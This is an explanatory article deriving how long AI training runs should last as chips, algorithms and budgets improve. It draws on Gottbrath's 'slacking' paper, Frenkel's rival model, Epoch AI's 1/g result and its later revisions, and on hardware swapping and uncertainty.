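# How long an AI training run should last when chips and algorithms keep improving and rivals compete

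## What is a training run, and why could starting later be better?

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A training run is one continuous round of this process, from the first step to the finished weights, on a cluster, a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one model together. The run length is the calendar time this takes. For the largest models it is usually two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission.

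Most of that time has traditionally gone to pretraining, the long first stage on large amounts of data. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then shapes the model for use. Developers also run many experiments before they commit to a final run, and together these use substantial computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, found that final runs took only a minority of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

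A developer with the money for a training run can start today or wait. Chips get faster for the same price and training methods improve, so a run that starts later makes more progress each day. If a run goes past a certain length, one that starts later will overtake it. That length depends on how quickly chips and methods improve, and the argument for it is older than modern AI.

### Counting the compute

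Engineers measure the work in a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The chips are specialised hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars apiece; Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. The total for a run, its training compute, is a product of four numbers:

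training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × run length

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. They never reach all of it, because data takes time to move through memory and some calculations have to wait for others to finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large runs.

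A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of about 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the training compute comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,384 H100s, used a similar amount, roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some fourteen times as much as the example.

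Another way to calculate training compute uses no chip data. Running one token (a fragment of a word) forward through a model takes about two operations per active parameter (a model weight in use). The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about four more per parameter. So training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two.

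The second formula is the useful one here because it gives the size of the job before anyone has bought a machine. A job of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 100 days on 10,000 chips, 50 days on 20,000 if utilisation stays the same, and almost three years on 1,000. The same job takes less time as clusters grow. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took two weeks to train, and Epoch AI calculates that the same run would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus cluster. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

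### Price-performance, software progress and growth rates

Those comparisons mix the effects of better chips and more spending. Colossus outperforms the 2020 cluster partly because its chips are better and partly because it has far more of them. Price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of chips buys, separates these effects. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much speed as a dollar spent on the older H100. Epoch AI finds that price-performance, averaged over all AI chips sold, has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023.

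The growth has been uneven, at about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over the market. Buyers therefore gained almost nothing by waiting through 2023, but a lot by waiting from mid-2024. The formulas below use a smooth curve, which is a fair approximation over several years but a poor one for any particular quarter.

Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about three times a year. At that rate, a model that needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP today would need only 10^25 a year from now. This figure is far less certain than the one for chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60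 times a year. A run's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain from software, which allows a fair comparison between runs from different years.

Reports usually give such trends as "X times a year", but the calculations use a continuous growth rate, g. A quantity that grows by a factor of X each year grows by X^t in t years, which equals e^(gt) if g = ln X, the natural logarithm of X. When trends combine, their factors multiply and their growth rates add. If chips improve 1.35 times a year and software 3 times, the figures Epoch AI has used for its own estimate, effective compute per dollar improves 4.05 times a year, which is a growth rate of 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40.

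The inverse, 1/g, is the e-folding time, which is how long a quantity takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. Most of what follows depends on it. The table gives it for four trends: the popular form of Moore's Law, under which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months; the recent trend in AI chips; the threefold estimate for software; and the cost of frontier training runs, which is growing 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

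| Trend | Factor per year | Growth rate g | Doubling time | e-folding time (1/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law, 18-month doubling | 1.59 | 0.46 | 18 months | 26 months |
| AI chip price-performance since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.40 | 21 months | 30 months |
| Software progress, threefold estimate | 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 10.9 months |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5 | 1.25 | 6.6 months | 9.6 months |

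### The slacker's calculation

The oldest clear statement of the case for waiting is *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from December 1999 by Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona. They asked when a scientist with a long calculation and a fixed budget should buy a computer. They jokingly call waiting "slacking", but their mathematics is sound.

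Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today. The scientist waits s months, buys a computer then, and runs the job on it to the end. By Moore's Law the later machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job takes N × 2^(−s/18) months, and the whole thing is over after

finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting adds to the first term and cuts the second. Consider the first month of delay. It costs one month. It also makes the machine about 3.9 per cent faster, which takes about N/26 months off the job. If N is less than 26 the delay loses time, and if N is more than 26 it gains time. The 26 is the e-folding time of Moore's Law, which the astronomers write as t_c:

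t_c = 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months

The same reasoning shows when to stop waiting. With each month of delay the remaining job gets shorter, so the next month saves less. Formally, the finish time is at its lowest where its rate of change with respect to s is zero:

1 − (N / t_c) × 2^(−s/18) = 0

which rearranges to 2^(s/18) = N / t_c. Taking logarithms gives the best wait:

s = t_c × ln(N / t_c)

Putting this back into the expression for the length of the job gives exactly t_c, whatever N was. So however big the calculation, the best plan is to wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months and then start. A job that already takes less than 26 months should start at once. (For such jobs the formula yields a negative wait, which the paper sets aside because it would require "anti-slack".)

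Their example is a job that would take 41.2 months on today's machine. The wait that finishes it soonest is 26 × ln(41.2/26), or about 12 months. The new computer then takes 26 months, so the job ends just under 38 months from now, 3.25 months sooner than if the scientist started immediately. Other waits for the same job give these results.

| Months of waiting | Months of computing | Finished after |
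|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 41.2 months |
| 6 | 32.7 | 38.7 months |
| 12 | 26.0 | 38.0 months |
| 18 | 20.6 | 38.6 months |
| 24 | 16.4 | 40.4 months |

The curve is very flat near its lowest point. Waiting anywhere from six to eighteen months finishes the job within a month of the best date, so a scientist who misjudges the pace of progress somewhat loses little time. The gain is also small for a job of this size. (The paper slightly overstates it, reading a five-month gain from a ten-month wait off its graph for a 40-month job, where the formula gives just under three.) Waiting saves a lot of time only when the job is several times longer than t_c. A ten-year calculation started after a 40-month wait would be finished in five and a half years, including the wait.

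At least one astronomer checked a real project against the rule. Metcalfe's (2001) University of Texas dissertation, *Computational Asteroseismology*, describes a home-made cluster of 64 stripped-down personal computers that searched through models of pulsating white dwarf stars. The project fell below the 26-month threshold, so Metcalfe reported that building the machine immediately had been better than waiting a year. But processor speeds quadrupled soon after the cluster was finished, so 16 new processors could have done the work of the 64.

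### The group that starts and the group that waits

Gottbrath and colleagues had one scientist choosing a date. Daan Frenkel, a chemist at Cambridge, wrote down the same mathematics thirteen years later with a rival in it. His subject was the ways in which computer simulations go wrong, and one of them is the temptation to launch a massive simulation of a problem just out of reach, in order to crack it before anyone else does. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, supposes that one group starts now on the most powerful computer available, which needs τ years for the job. The competition decides to wait t years for a faster machine. Since 26 months is 2.17 years, the rival finishes after

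t + τ × e^(−t/2.17) years

If τ is below 2.17 years, the group that starts first wins, however long the rival waits. If τ is above 2.17 years, a rival who starts at the best moment wins, finishing 2.17 × [ln(τ/2.17) + 1] years after the first group starts. For example, if the job takes five years on today's best machine, the rival waits about 22 months, runs for 26, and publishes after four years, a year before the first group.

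A lone scientist who starts a five-year job too early gets the answer later than necessary, but in Frenkel's version a rival may also publish the result before the first group finishes. This isn't yet a full account of competition, because the first group never reacts to its rival. It could also see the advantage of starting later, and then both groups would wait the same 22 months and tie.

Frenkel calls the calculation "very oversimplified" and points out that Moore's Law is an extrapolation that will fail some day. He adds that τ is clock time, not processor time. A job that needs a hundred processor-years is no reason to wait if a hundred processors can finish it in one year. Training runs can also be divided among chips, so an AI developer can partly choose the run length by choosing the size of the cluster.

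### What is different about AI

Both calculations give the finishing date for a job of known size. An AI training run has no natural size, because more compute generally gives a more capable model and a developer can always use more. The release date is closer to fixed, because a model has to come out while it can still compete with others. The useful question is therefore how much compute a run can complete before that date. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) sets up the problem this way, with a fixed deadline and a free choice of when to start.

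Methods also improve much faster than chips do under Moore's Law. Frenkel's formula counts only hardware, although he remarks in the same paper that better algorithms had in some cases sped up simulations more than sixty years of faster hardware. In AI the omission would be serious. If software improves threefold a year, each year of waiting cuts the computation a run needs by two thirds, in addition to the gain from new chips. Assuming, as these calculations do, that a run keeps the methods it started with, counting software as well as chips lowers the 26-month threshold to less than a year.

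Gottbrath and colleagues state their result for "fixed budgets", which is a reasonable description of an astronomy grant. But frontier developers' spending on training has been growing 3.5-fold each year. A developer whose budget follows that trend can buy about five times the computing speed by waiting a year, and most of the increase comes from the extra money rather than better chips. On the face of it, this is a strong further reason to start late.

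The case for waiting depends on the assumption, made in both of the older calculations, that nobody upgrades the computer once the job has begun. Frenkel admits that this is "somewhat" unrealistic. Metcalfe regretted not spending a few hundred dollars more at the outset on circuit boards that accept faster processors, because three years later new processors alone would have nearly tripled the cluster's speed. If a developer can add chips to a cluster during the run, there is much less reason to delay the run until the money arrives.

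## How long should a run last if chips and algorithms improve steadily?

Sevilla and colleagues, who published their calculation at Epoch AI in August 2022, begin with the same assumption that nobody upgrades the computer during the job. Their developer spends a fixed sum on chips on the day the run starts, and those chips work until the deadline. (Letting the budget grow, or adding new chips in mid-run, changes the answer, and they treat both as separate cases.)

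### Deriving the limit

Call the deadline T and the starting date S, both in years, so that the run length is L = T − S. Let H(t) be price-performance at time t. It grows at a steady rate g from a starting value H₀:

H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

A dollar spent at time S buys a speed of H(S), and the chips then run for T − S years. By the deadline that dollar has yielded

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

The first factor rises as the developer waits and the second falls. To find the date that makes their product largest, differentiate with respect to S. Because H grows at rate g, its own rate of change is g × H, and the product rule gives

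dF/dS = g × H(S) × (T − S) − H(S)

The first term is the gain from faster chips and the second is the loss from having less time to use them. Taking out the common factor leaves

dF/dS = H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

H(S) is never zero, so the whole expression is zero only when the bracket is:

g × (T − S) = 1, and therefore L = T − S = 1/g

The bracket is positive while more than 1/g years remain and negative after that, so waiting increases the run's total compute until 1/g years remain and then reduces it. The optimal run length is therefore 1/g years, which is the e-folding time of whatever is improving (the time it takes to grow by a factor of e).

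Suppose chips improve at g = 0.281, or 32 per cent a year. With ten years to go, waiting a year to start uses up a tenth of the time but makes the chips 32 per cent faster, so the run ends with 19 per cent more compute than if it had started immediately. With two years to go, the same wait uses up half the time, and the run ends with a third less compute.

The budget does not affect the best starting date. A budget of B dollars yields B × F(S), so it multiplies the yield of every starting date by the same factor. H₀ does not affect the best date for the same reason. Extra money buys extra chips that work side by side, so a richer developer trains a larger model in the same time. Moving the deadline a year later moves the best start a year later and leaves the length of the run unchanged. If the deadline is already less than 1/g away, the best starting date has passed and the developer should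 begin at once.

Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the model with a budget of $1 billion, a deadline of 2030 and a price-performance of 6.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar in 2022. With g = 0.281, the formula gives these totals for chips that run at full speed throughout.

| Start of run | Run length | Speed bought (FLOP/s) | Training compute by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 years | 6.3 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
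| 2024 | 6 years | 1.1 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^28 |
| Mid-2026 | 3.55 years | 2.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^28 |
| 2028 | 2 years | 3.4 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 1 year | 4.5 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

A realistic utilisation, if it stays constant, shrinks every row by the same proportion and so doesn't move the best date.

### The two results of 2022

The rate of 0.281 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, and ln 2 / 2.46 is about 0.281. If only chips improve, the optimal run length is 1/0.281, or about 3.55 years.

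This figure is fairly robust for its period. The 95 per cent confidence interval on the doubling time, 2.24 to 2.72 years, corresponds to runs of 3.2 to 3.9 years. Chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning improved somewhat faster, which implies runs of 3.0 years. The best chips on the market in each month improved somewhat more slowly, which implies runs of 4.3 years. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that runs of more than four years were unlikely for any notable model, at least where developers try to get the most compute per dollar.

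Software progress shortens the limit a great deal. If the developer fixes its methods at the start of the run, as it does its chips, the quantity to maximise is effective compute:

E(S) = A(S) × H(S) × (T − S)

Here A(S) is the gain from software by the starting date. If A also grows exponentially, the same derivation holds, with g now the sum of the two growth rates.

Sevilla and colleagues based the software rate on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown found that training a network from scratch to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Over seven years, that is a rate of ln 44 / 7 = 0.541 per year. Adding the hardware rate gives 0.281 + 0.541 = 0.822, and 1/0.822 is 1.22 years, or 14.6 months, which is the source of the "14-15 months" in the headline.

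The factor of 44 depends partly on how long the original AlexNet trained. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data, which would have been enough, the gain would have been 30-fold, and the optimal run would lengthen only to 15.6 months. The bigger doubt is whether image recognition is a good guide to language models. Sevilla and colleagues call the software rate the largest uncertainty in their model and suspect that some kinds of progress were faster than 0.541, which would make the limit shorter. When Epoch AI later redid the calculation with newer rates, the same scenario gave 8.6 months.

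The 2022 report also gives figures of "less than 3 months" and "2.5 months". Both come from an error in a third scenario, which adds growing budgets. The calculation used 3.84 for the growth of investment instead of 1.03. Epoch AI corrected the table on its own site to 6.5 months in June 2023, but left the old figures in the surrounding text. Sevilla and colleagues' forum copy of the report still has the error in both its text and its table. The error did not affect the figures of 3.55 and 1.22 years.

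### The same answer for a job of fixed size

Gottbrath et al. and Frenkel asked instead how to finish a job of fixed size as early as possible. Their best run also lasts one e-folding time, 1/g.

A run of length 1/g both completes the most compute by a given date and finishes a given job earliest. If a run of any other length finishes the job on some day, a run of length 1/g with the same budget and end date would complete more compute, so it would finish the job sooner.

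In this version, a developer's budget determines how long it should wait before training. Suppose a job would take ten years on the cluster a developer can afford now, and effective compute per dollar grows at a rate of 0.822 per year. The best plan is to wait 2.6 years and then train for 1.2, finishing after 3.8 years. A developer with ten times the money could do the job in one year today, which is already less than 1.22 years, so it should start immediately.

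### How much a wrong length costs

A maximum can be sharp or flat, and this one is flat. To see how flat, write the compute per dollar in terms of L. A run of length L that ends at T starts at T − L, so it yields

F = H₀ × e^(g(T − L)) × L

At the optimum, L = 1/g, this equals H₀ × e^(gT − 1) / g. Dividing the first by the second cancels H₀ and T and leaves

share of the best result = gL × e^(1 − gL)

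Only the product gL matters, which is the run length as a multiple of the optimum. The table's second column uses the 14.6-month optimum, and the last column gives the extra money a developer would have to spend to make up the shortfall.

| Length relative to optimum | Run length if the optimum is 14.6 months | Share of best result | Extra spending to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3.7 months | 53% | 89% |
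| One half | 7.3 months | 82% | 21% |
| Three quarters | 11 months | 96% | 4% |
| Optimum | 14.6 months | 100% | none |
| One and a half | 22 months | 91% | 10% |
| Double | 29 months | 74% | 36% |
| Triple | 44 months | 41% | 146% |

A developer whose run is 20 per cent shorter or longer than 14.6 months loses only about 2 per cent of its effective compute. That makes 14.6 months a rough limit, and a developer with another reason to run for ten or twenty months loses little by doing so. In the model, a run of three or four months, which is typical of the largest models, gives up roughly half the compute that the same money could have bought, but a developer may have good reasons to accept that.

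The penalty becomes severe only for very long runs. At g = 0.822, a five-year run would end with 18 per cent of the effective compute that the same budget could have delivered by the same date. This is relevant to a worry in AI policy that somebody might train a very capable model for years in secret. When asked in the forum discussion why the team had published its result, Besiroglu said one reason was that such a model was now less likely to catch people off guard. The formula supports this for developers with similar budgets, but a secret developer that spent more than five times as much as everyone else could still make up the difference.

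### What if nobody has a deadline?

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the limit on run length applies even if no single developer has a deadline. They acknowledge that few developers have a release date they can't move, and that researchers are often happy to wait longer for results. But many laboratories start runs at different times. Among the models released in a given quarter, the one with the most compute will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the optimal length, and models from much shorter or longer runs will look weak in comparison.

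The same limit of 1/g years applies without a deadline if a developer cares only about how its model compares on release. After L years, a run that started today with no planned end has done an amount of compute proportional to L. The best model that a rival with the same budget could release on that day comes from a run started 1/g years before release, and its compute grows as e^(gL). The ratio of the first run's compute to the rival's is gL × e^(1 − gL), the same expression as before. The first run therefore gains on the best possible rival until L reaches 1/g, then falls further behind every day, even though its own total is still rising.

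One reader of the forum version suggested calling this "The Craig Venter Principle", after the biologist whose company set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome in two years. The public Human Genome Project had started in 1990, but Venter's company had newer methods, and both finished a first draft at about the same time.

The weak point in the reply is its assumption that rivals have the same budget. According to the table, a laboratory that spends 21 per cent more than its rival can train for half the optimal time and still match it. Spending on frontier runs is growing so fast that gaps of that size must be common, and the most compute-intensive model of a quarter may be the one that cost the most. Competition of this kind would eliminate a three-year run, but it would hardly distinguish between runs of eight and fourteen months.

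*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a critique written in 2023 during a mentorship programme that Epoch AI ran with Harvard students, argues that developers want a model soon as well as a model with a lot of compute. It keeps the fixed-deadline answer only as an upper bound, because a developer who values speed will choose a shorter run than one who looks only at compute per dollar.

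The critique's stronger objection is that the model charges the whole price of the chips to one run, although the developer can use them or rent them out afterwards. Buying late is therefore much cheaper than the model implies. A developer that could rent any number of chips for any period should wait until the last moment and rent an enormous number, but in practice training doesn't divide efficiently among unlimited chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't cover a developer that rents a small part of the available capacity, and they expect such a developer to train for less time. This correction also makes runs shorter, so 1/g could still be an upper bound, but it is a poor forecast of how long a developer will actually train.

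### What if progress comes in jumps, or nobody can predict it?

The model assumes that chips improve a little every day. In reality, a new generation arrives every year or two, and a developer that waits three months between chip releases gets the same chips as before. The 2023 critique emphasizes this because most runs are too short to overlap with a new release. Sevilla and colleagues reply that the main conclusions would roughly hold if chips improved in steps, though the optimal run length would occasionally shift by a few months.

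That is about right on average, but the shift can be larger than a few months. If the 2022 rates hold but chips improve by 75 per cent in a single step every two years while software improves smoothly, software is the only reason to wait between releases. The best run length is then 1/0.541 years, or 22 months, unless a new chip comes out between 6 and 22 months before the deadline, in which case the best plan is to start on its release day. The optimal length can therefore be anything from 6 to 22 months, depending on where the deadline falls in the release cycle. The smooth model's 14.6 months is near the middle of that range.

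A developer may not know when the next chip will come or how good it will be. Sevilla and colleagues leave this uncertainty out of their model, but they borrow the idea from portfolio theory that investors who are unsure about the future avoid locking up money in long projects. By this reasoning, uncertainty pushes developers towards shorter runs, and the published limits are too high.

Uncertainty about the rate of progress can shorten the best run. Suppose that effective compute per dollar will grow at a rate of either 0.40 or 1.24 a year, with equal chances, so that the average is still 0.82. The deadline is three years away and the developer must fix its starting date now. The run with the highest expected compute then lasts just under 11 months, compared with 14.6 months if the rate were certain to be 0.82. The developer gains more compute by waiting if progress is fast than it loses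 by waiting if progress is slow. This assumes that the developer values each extra FLOP equally. If it values each doubling of compute equally, the best length is again 14.6 months.

The broader argument doesn't depend on how the developer values compute. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has gone up, has an expected profit of $386. A firm that waits loses a year of sales but avoids being stuck with the factory if the price falls.

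A developer that waits to buy chips can also see the next generation before it commits. Unlike a factory for unwanted widgets, chips remain useful after a disappointing run, so the analogy is loose. Pindyck treats computers as an intermediate case, because they resell for well below their purchase price even when new. Waiting is also less valuable when delay is harmful, for instance when a competitor is about to enter the market.

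Breakdowns are another reason to be cautious about long runs. Meta's engineers kept a log while training their OPT language model on a cluster of 128 machines, and they couldn't train for more than a day or two without a failure that somebody had to fix by hand. A developer planning a longer run has to allow for more of these failures.

AI investors seem likely to reason about whole clusters in Pindyck's way too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will expand computing power perhaps tenfold at a time, look at the returns and then decide again, because a thousandfold expansion that failed would be ruinous. But according to the same analysis, buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years, so the developer has to commit long before the run begins.

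With delays like that, uncertainty can be a reason to invest sooner. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty reduces investment when the lag between spending and use is short. When the lag is long enough, some added uncertainty increases investment, but beyond a certain point more uncertainty reduces it. A run on a cluster that already exists has a short lag, so the case for a shorter commitment holds for it. A developer that must first construct a building may do better to order early, even without knowing which chips will go into it.

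## What changes if budgets grow and new chips arrive during the run?

The derivation of L = 1/g assumes that a developer has a fixed budget and spends it all on one day. Sevilla and colleagues relax both assumptions. On the same 2022 inputs, the optimal run length ranges from 6.5 months to more than three years.

### Waiting for money

Training budgets have been rising, so a developer that waits has more money as well as better chips to spend it on. Write I(t) for the money the developer has raised by date t. It grows at a rate g_I, while price-performance grows at g_H. If the developer spends everything it has on the starting day and buys nothing afterwards, its compute by the deadline is

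F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S)

The product H × I grows at the sum of the two rates, so the earlier derivation still applies and the best run length is 1/(g_H + g_I).

Sevilla and colleagues estimated budget growth from the training compute of large runs, which had been doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.31 a year. They attributed 0.281 of that to better chips and the remaining 1.03 to spending, which means spending rose 2.8-fold each year. The best run then lasts 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months. Adding software progress at 0.541 brings the total rate to 1.85 and shortens the best run to 6.5 months. The estimate of spending growth has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

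The 9.1-month run yields the most total compute, but not the most compute per dollar. It starts 2.8 years later than the 3.55-year run that better chips alone would justify, and by then the developer has about 18 times as much to spend. Each dollar buys less than half as much compute because the chips run for so little time, but the total is still eight times as large. A developer that counted the extra money as a cost, instead of taking budget growth as given, would choose a longer run.

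### Adding chips during the run

The result also depends on the developer being unable to use money that arrives after the run starts. But a developer can pause a run, save the weights and the state of the optimizer (the running statistics that the training software uses to choose each adjustment), and resume on different chips. Sevilla and colleagues call this hardware swapping. It doesn't help a developer with a fixed budget, which should spend it all at the single best moment anyway. With a growing budget, the developer can start on the chips it can afford now and buy more as money comes in.

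The compute by the deadline then has two parts:

F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ₛᵀ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

The first term is the work done by the chips bought at the start. In the second, I′(u) is the rate at which new money arrives at time u. That money buys chips at the price-performance available then, H(u), and they run for the remaining T − u years. The integral adds up the work from all these later purchases.

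Now suppose the developer puts off the start a little. Write V for H(S) × I(S), the computing speed of the first purchase, with L = T − S as before. The rate of change of F is

dF/dS = V × [(g_H + g_I) × L − 1] − V × g_I × L

The first term is the one from the case without swapping, where waiting brings better chips and more money. The second is new. Money that arrives during the delay joins the first purchase, so it drops out of the later ones. Either way it buys the same chips on the same day and they run for the same time, so the developer gains nothing from having waited for it. The two g_I terms cancel and leave

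dF/dS = V × (g_H × L − 1)

which is zero when L = 1/g_H. The best run is back to 3.55 years, as if budgets weren't growing.

The 3.55-year figure is a much weaker limit than before. In a run of that length, chips bought after the start do 94 per cent of the work, so the starting date hardly matters. A two-year run reaches 98 per cent of the best total, and a ten-year run reaches 99.7 per cent. Starting far too early wastes only the small budget the developer had at the time. If better chips were the only reason to wait, and developers could add chips freely, the model would put almost no upper limit on run length.

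### When the method stays fixed

Software progress restores the limit on run length if a developer keeps its initial training method and model design until the end. Developers can add chips to a run more easily than they can change the method or design, though how far they do keep these fixed is a separate question. Sevilla and colleagues' report had no figure for the combination of growing budgets, new chips and software progress until May 2026, when they added one and credited Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it.

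The quantity to maximise is the whole expression for F(S), both parts, multiplied by A(S), the gain from software by the starting date. Waiting still improves the chips only for the first purchase, since the later ones happen on the same days regardless. But it improves the method for all the chips, including those the developer hasn't bought yet. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I / (g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1

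where g_S is the rate of software progress. The exponential comes from the later purchases. The longer the run, the more of its work falls to chips that arrive after the start, and all of that work uses the old method. No rearrangement isolates L, but trial and error finds it quickly. With g_H = 0.281, g_I = 1.03 and g_S = 0.541, the equation becomes

0.397 × L + 0.324 × (e^(1.311 × L) − 1) = 1

At L = 0.75 the left side is 0.84, so the run is too short. At L = 1 it is 1.28, so the run is too long. At L = 0.85 it is 0.337 + 0.664, or 1.001. The solution is 0.849 years, or 10.2 months, which agrees with the published figure.

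The table compares the three cases with a growing budget. Each column shows compute (effective compute in the last column) as a share of the column's best result.

| Run length | No swapping, chips only | Swapping, chips only | Swapping, with the method fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 57% | 90% |
| 9.1 months | 100% | 73% | over 99% |
| 10.2 months | over 99% | 77% | 100% |
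| 1 year | 96% | 82% | 99% |
| 2 years | 52% | 98% | 68% |
| 3.55 years | 12% | 100% | 30% |
| 5 years | 3% | over 99% | 14% |

Growing budgets shorten the best run when developers can swap hardware but can't change the training method. With software progress, the best run is 14.6 months on a fixed budget and 10.2 months on a growing one. Epoch AI left budget growth out of its later update, reasoning that developers can, with engineering effort, add newly acquired chips mid-run. That reasoning holds for chips alone, but the update also includes software progress. Leaving out budgets then makes the limit too long, by about 40 per cent on the 2022 inputs. The conclusion of Sevilla and colleagues' report has the same problem, since it still gives the fixed-budget figure of 1.2 years as the lower end of the range with swapping.

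### Can a developer really add chips to a run?

Stopping a run of several months a few times to add new chips wastes little time. According to *LiveR* (2026), a paper on resizing runs in progress, a stop and restart takes minutes, which is a serious delay only for jobs such as those on discounted cloud machines that may be withdrawn at two minutes' notice. Large runs stop far more often than that anyway. *ElasWave* (2025), which describes another system for resizing runs, cites a Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips that was interrupted roughly every three hours.

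Mixing old and new chips is harder. In conventional training, every chip finishes its share of a step before any chip starts the next, so fast new chips sometimes wait for slow old ones. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tried to remove the wait by dividing the chips into groups that each trained their own copy of the model. A central program merged the copies piece by piece in the background, so if one group was late, the others could carry on.

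The researchers tested this on two generations of Google's TPU chips at once, with four groups of each. The slowest groups ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added random variation in speed. When the central program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When it didn't wait, they did useful work 100 per cent of the time, but the model was worse, with an average score on image tasks of 25.7 instead of 37.6. Adding a short grace period for slower groups to send their updates brought the scores back to the level of the run that waited for every group, without idling any chips.

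A second test is closer to what the swapping equation assumes. The researchers started with four groups and added more during the run, and the enlarged cluster did half of the total work. When it had four times as many groups, the run took 62 per cent of its original time, almost exactly what perfect division of the work would give. Conventional training took 80 per cent, and with smaller additions it took slightly longer than with none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to conventional training because the added chips were in distant places. A developer that installs new chips next to the old ones would lose less time.

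Both tests used models of 2 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a short account of the same work, also describes a 12-billion-parameter model that the team trained across four US regions. Free hardware swapping is therefore still an assumption for the largest runs, though no longer a far-fetched one.

### Waiting for one big jump

Often a developer is waiting for a delivery of next-generation chips or for a new building to open. Suppose the new cluster will arrive in w months and will be m times as fast as the present one. The deadline is D months away, and the run can use only one of the two clusters.

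If it starts now, it completes D months of work at the present speed. If it waits, it completes m × (D − w). Waiting wins when

m × (D − w) > D, which rearranges to D > m × w / (m − 1)

If a cluster four times as fast arrives in six months, waiting for it yields more total computation only when the deadline is more than 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 months away. A developer with a deadline in seven months should start now, and one with a year should wait. Waiting also finishes a fixed-size job sooner if the job would take more than eight months on the present cluster.

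| Speed of new cluster | Arrives in 6 months | Arrives in 12 months | Arrives in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 10 times | 6.7 months | 13.3 months | 26.7 months |

The threshold cannot fall below w, however fast the new cluster is, so once m is large, the arrival date matters more than the speed. If the cluster is six months away, making it ten times as fast instead of four times lowers the threshold by little more than a month. If the cluster that is four times as fast arrives three months later, the threshold rises by four months.

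For example, Nvidia (2026) announced in January 2026 that its Rubin platform would train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation, Blackwell. In November, Nvidia reported that the main Rubin system had shipped. The platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A developer that accepted the January figure and expected to replace each Blackwell chip with a Rubin chip after nine months faced a threshold of 12 months, so it should have started on Blackwell for a model due before January 2027.

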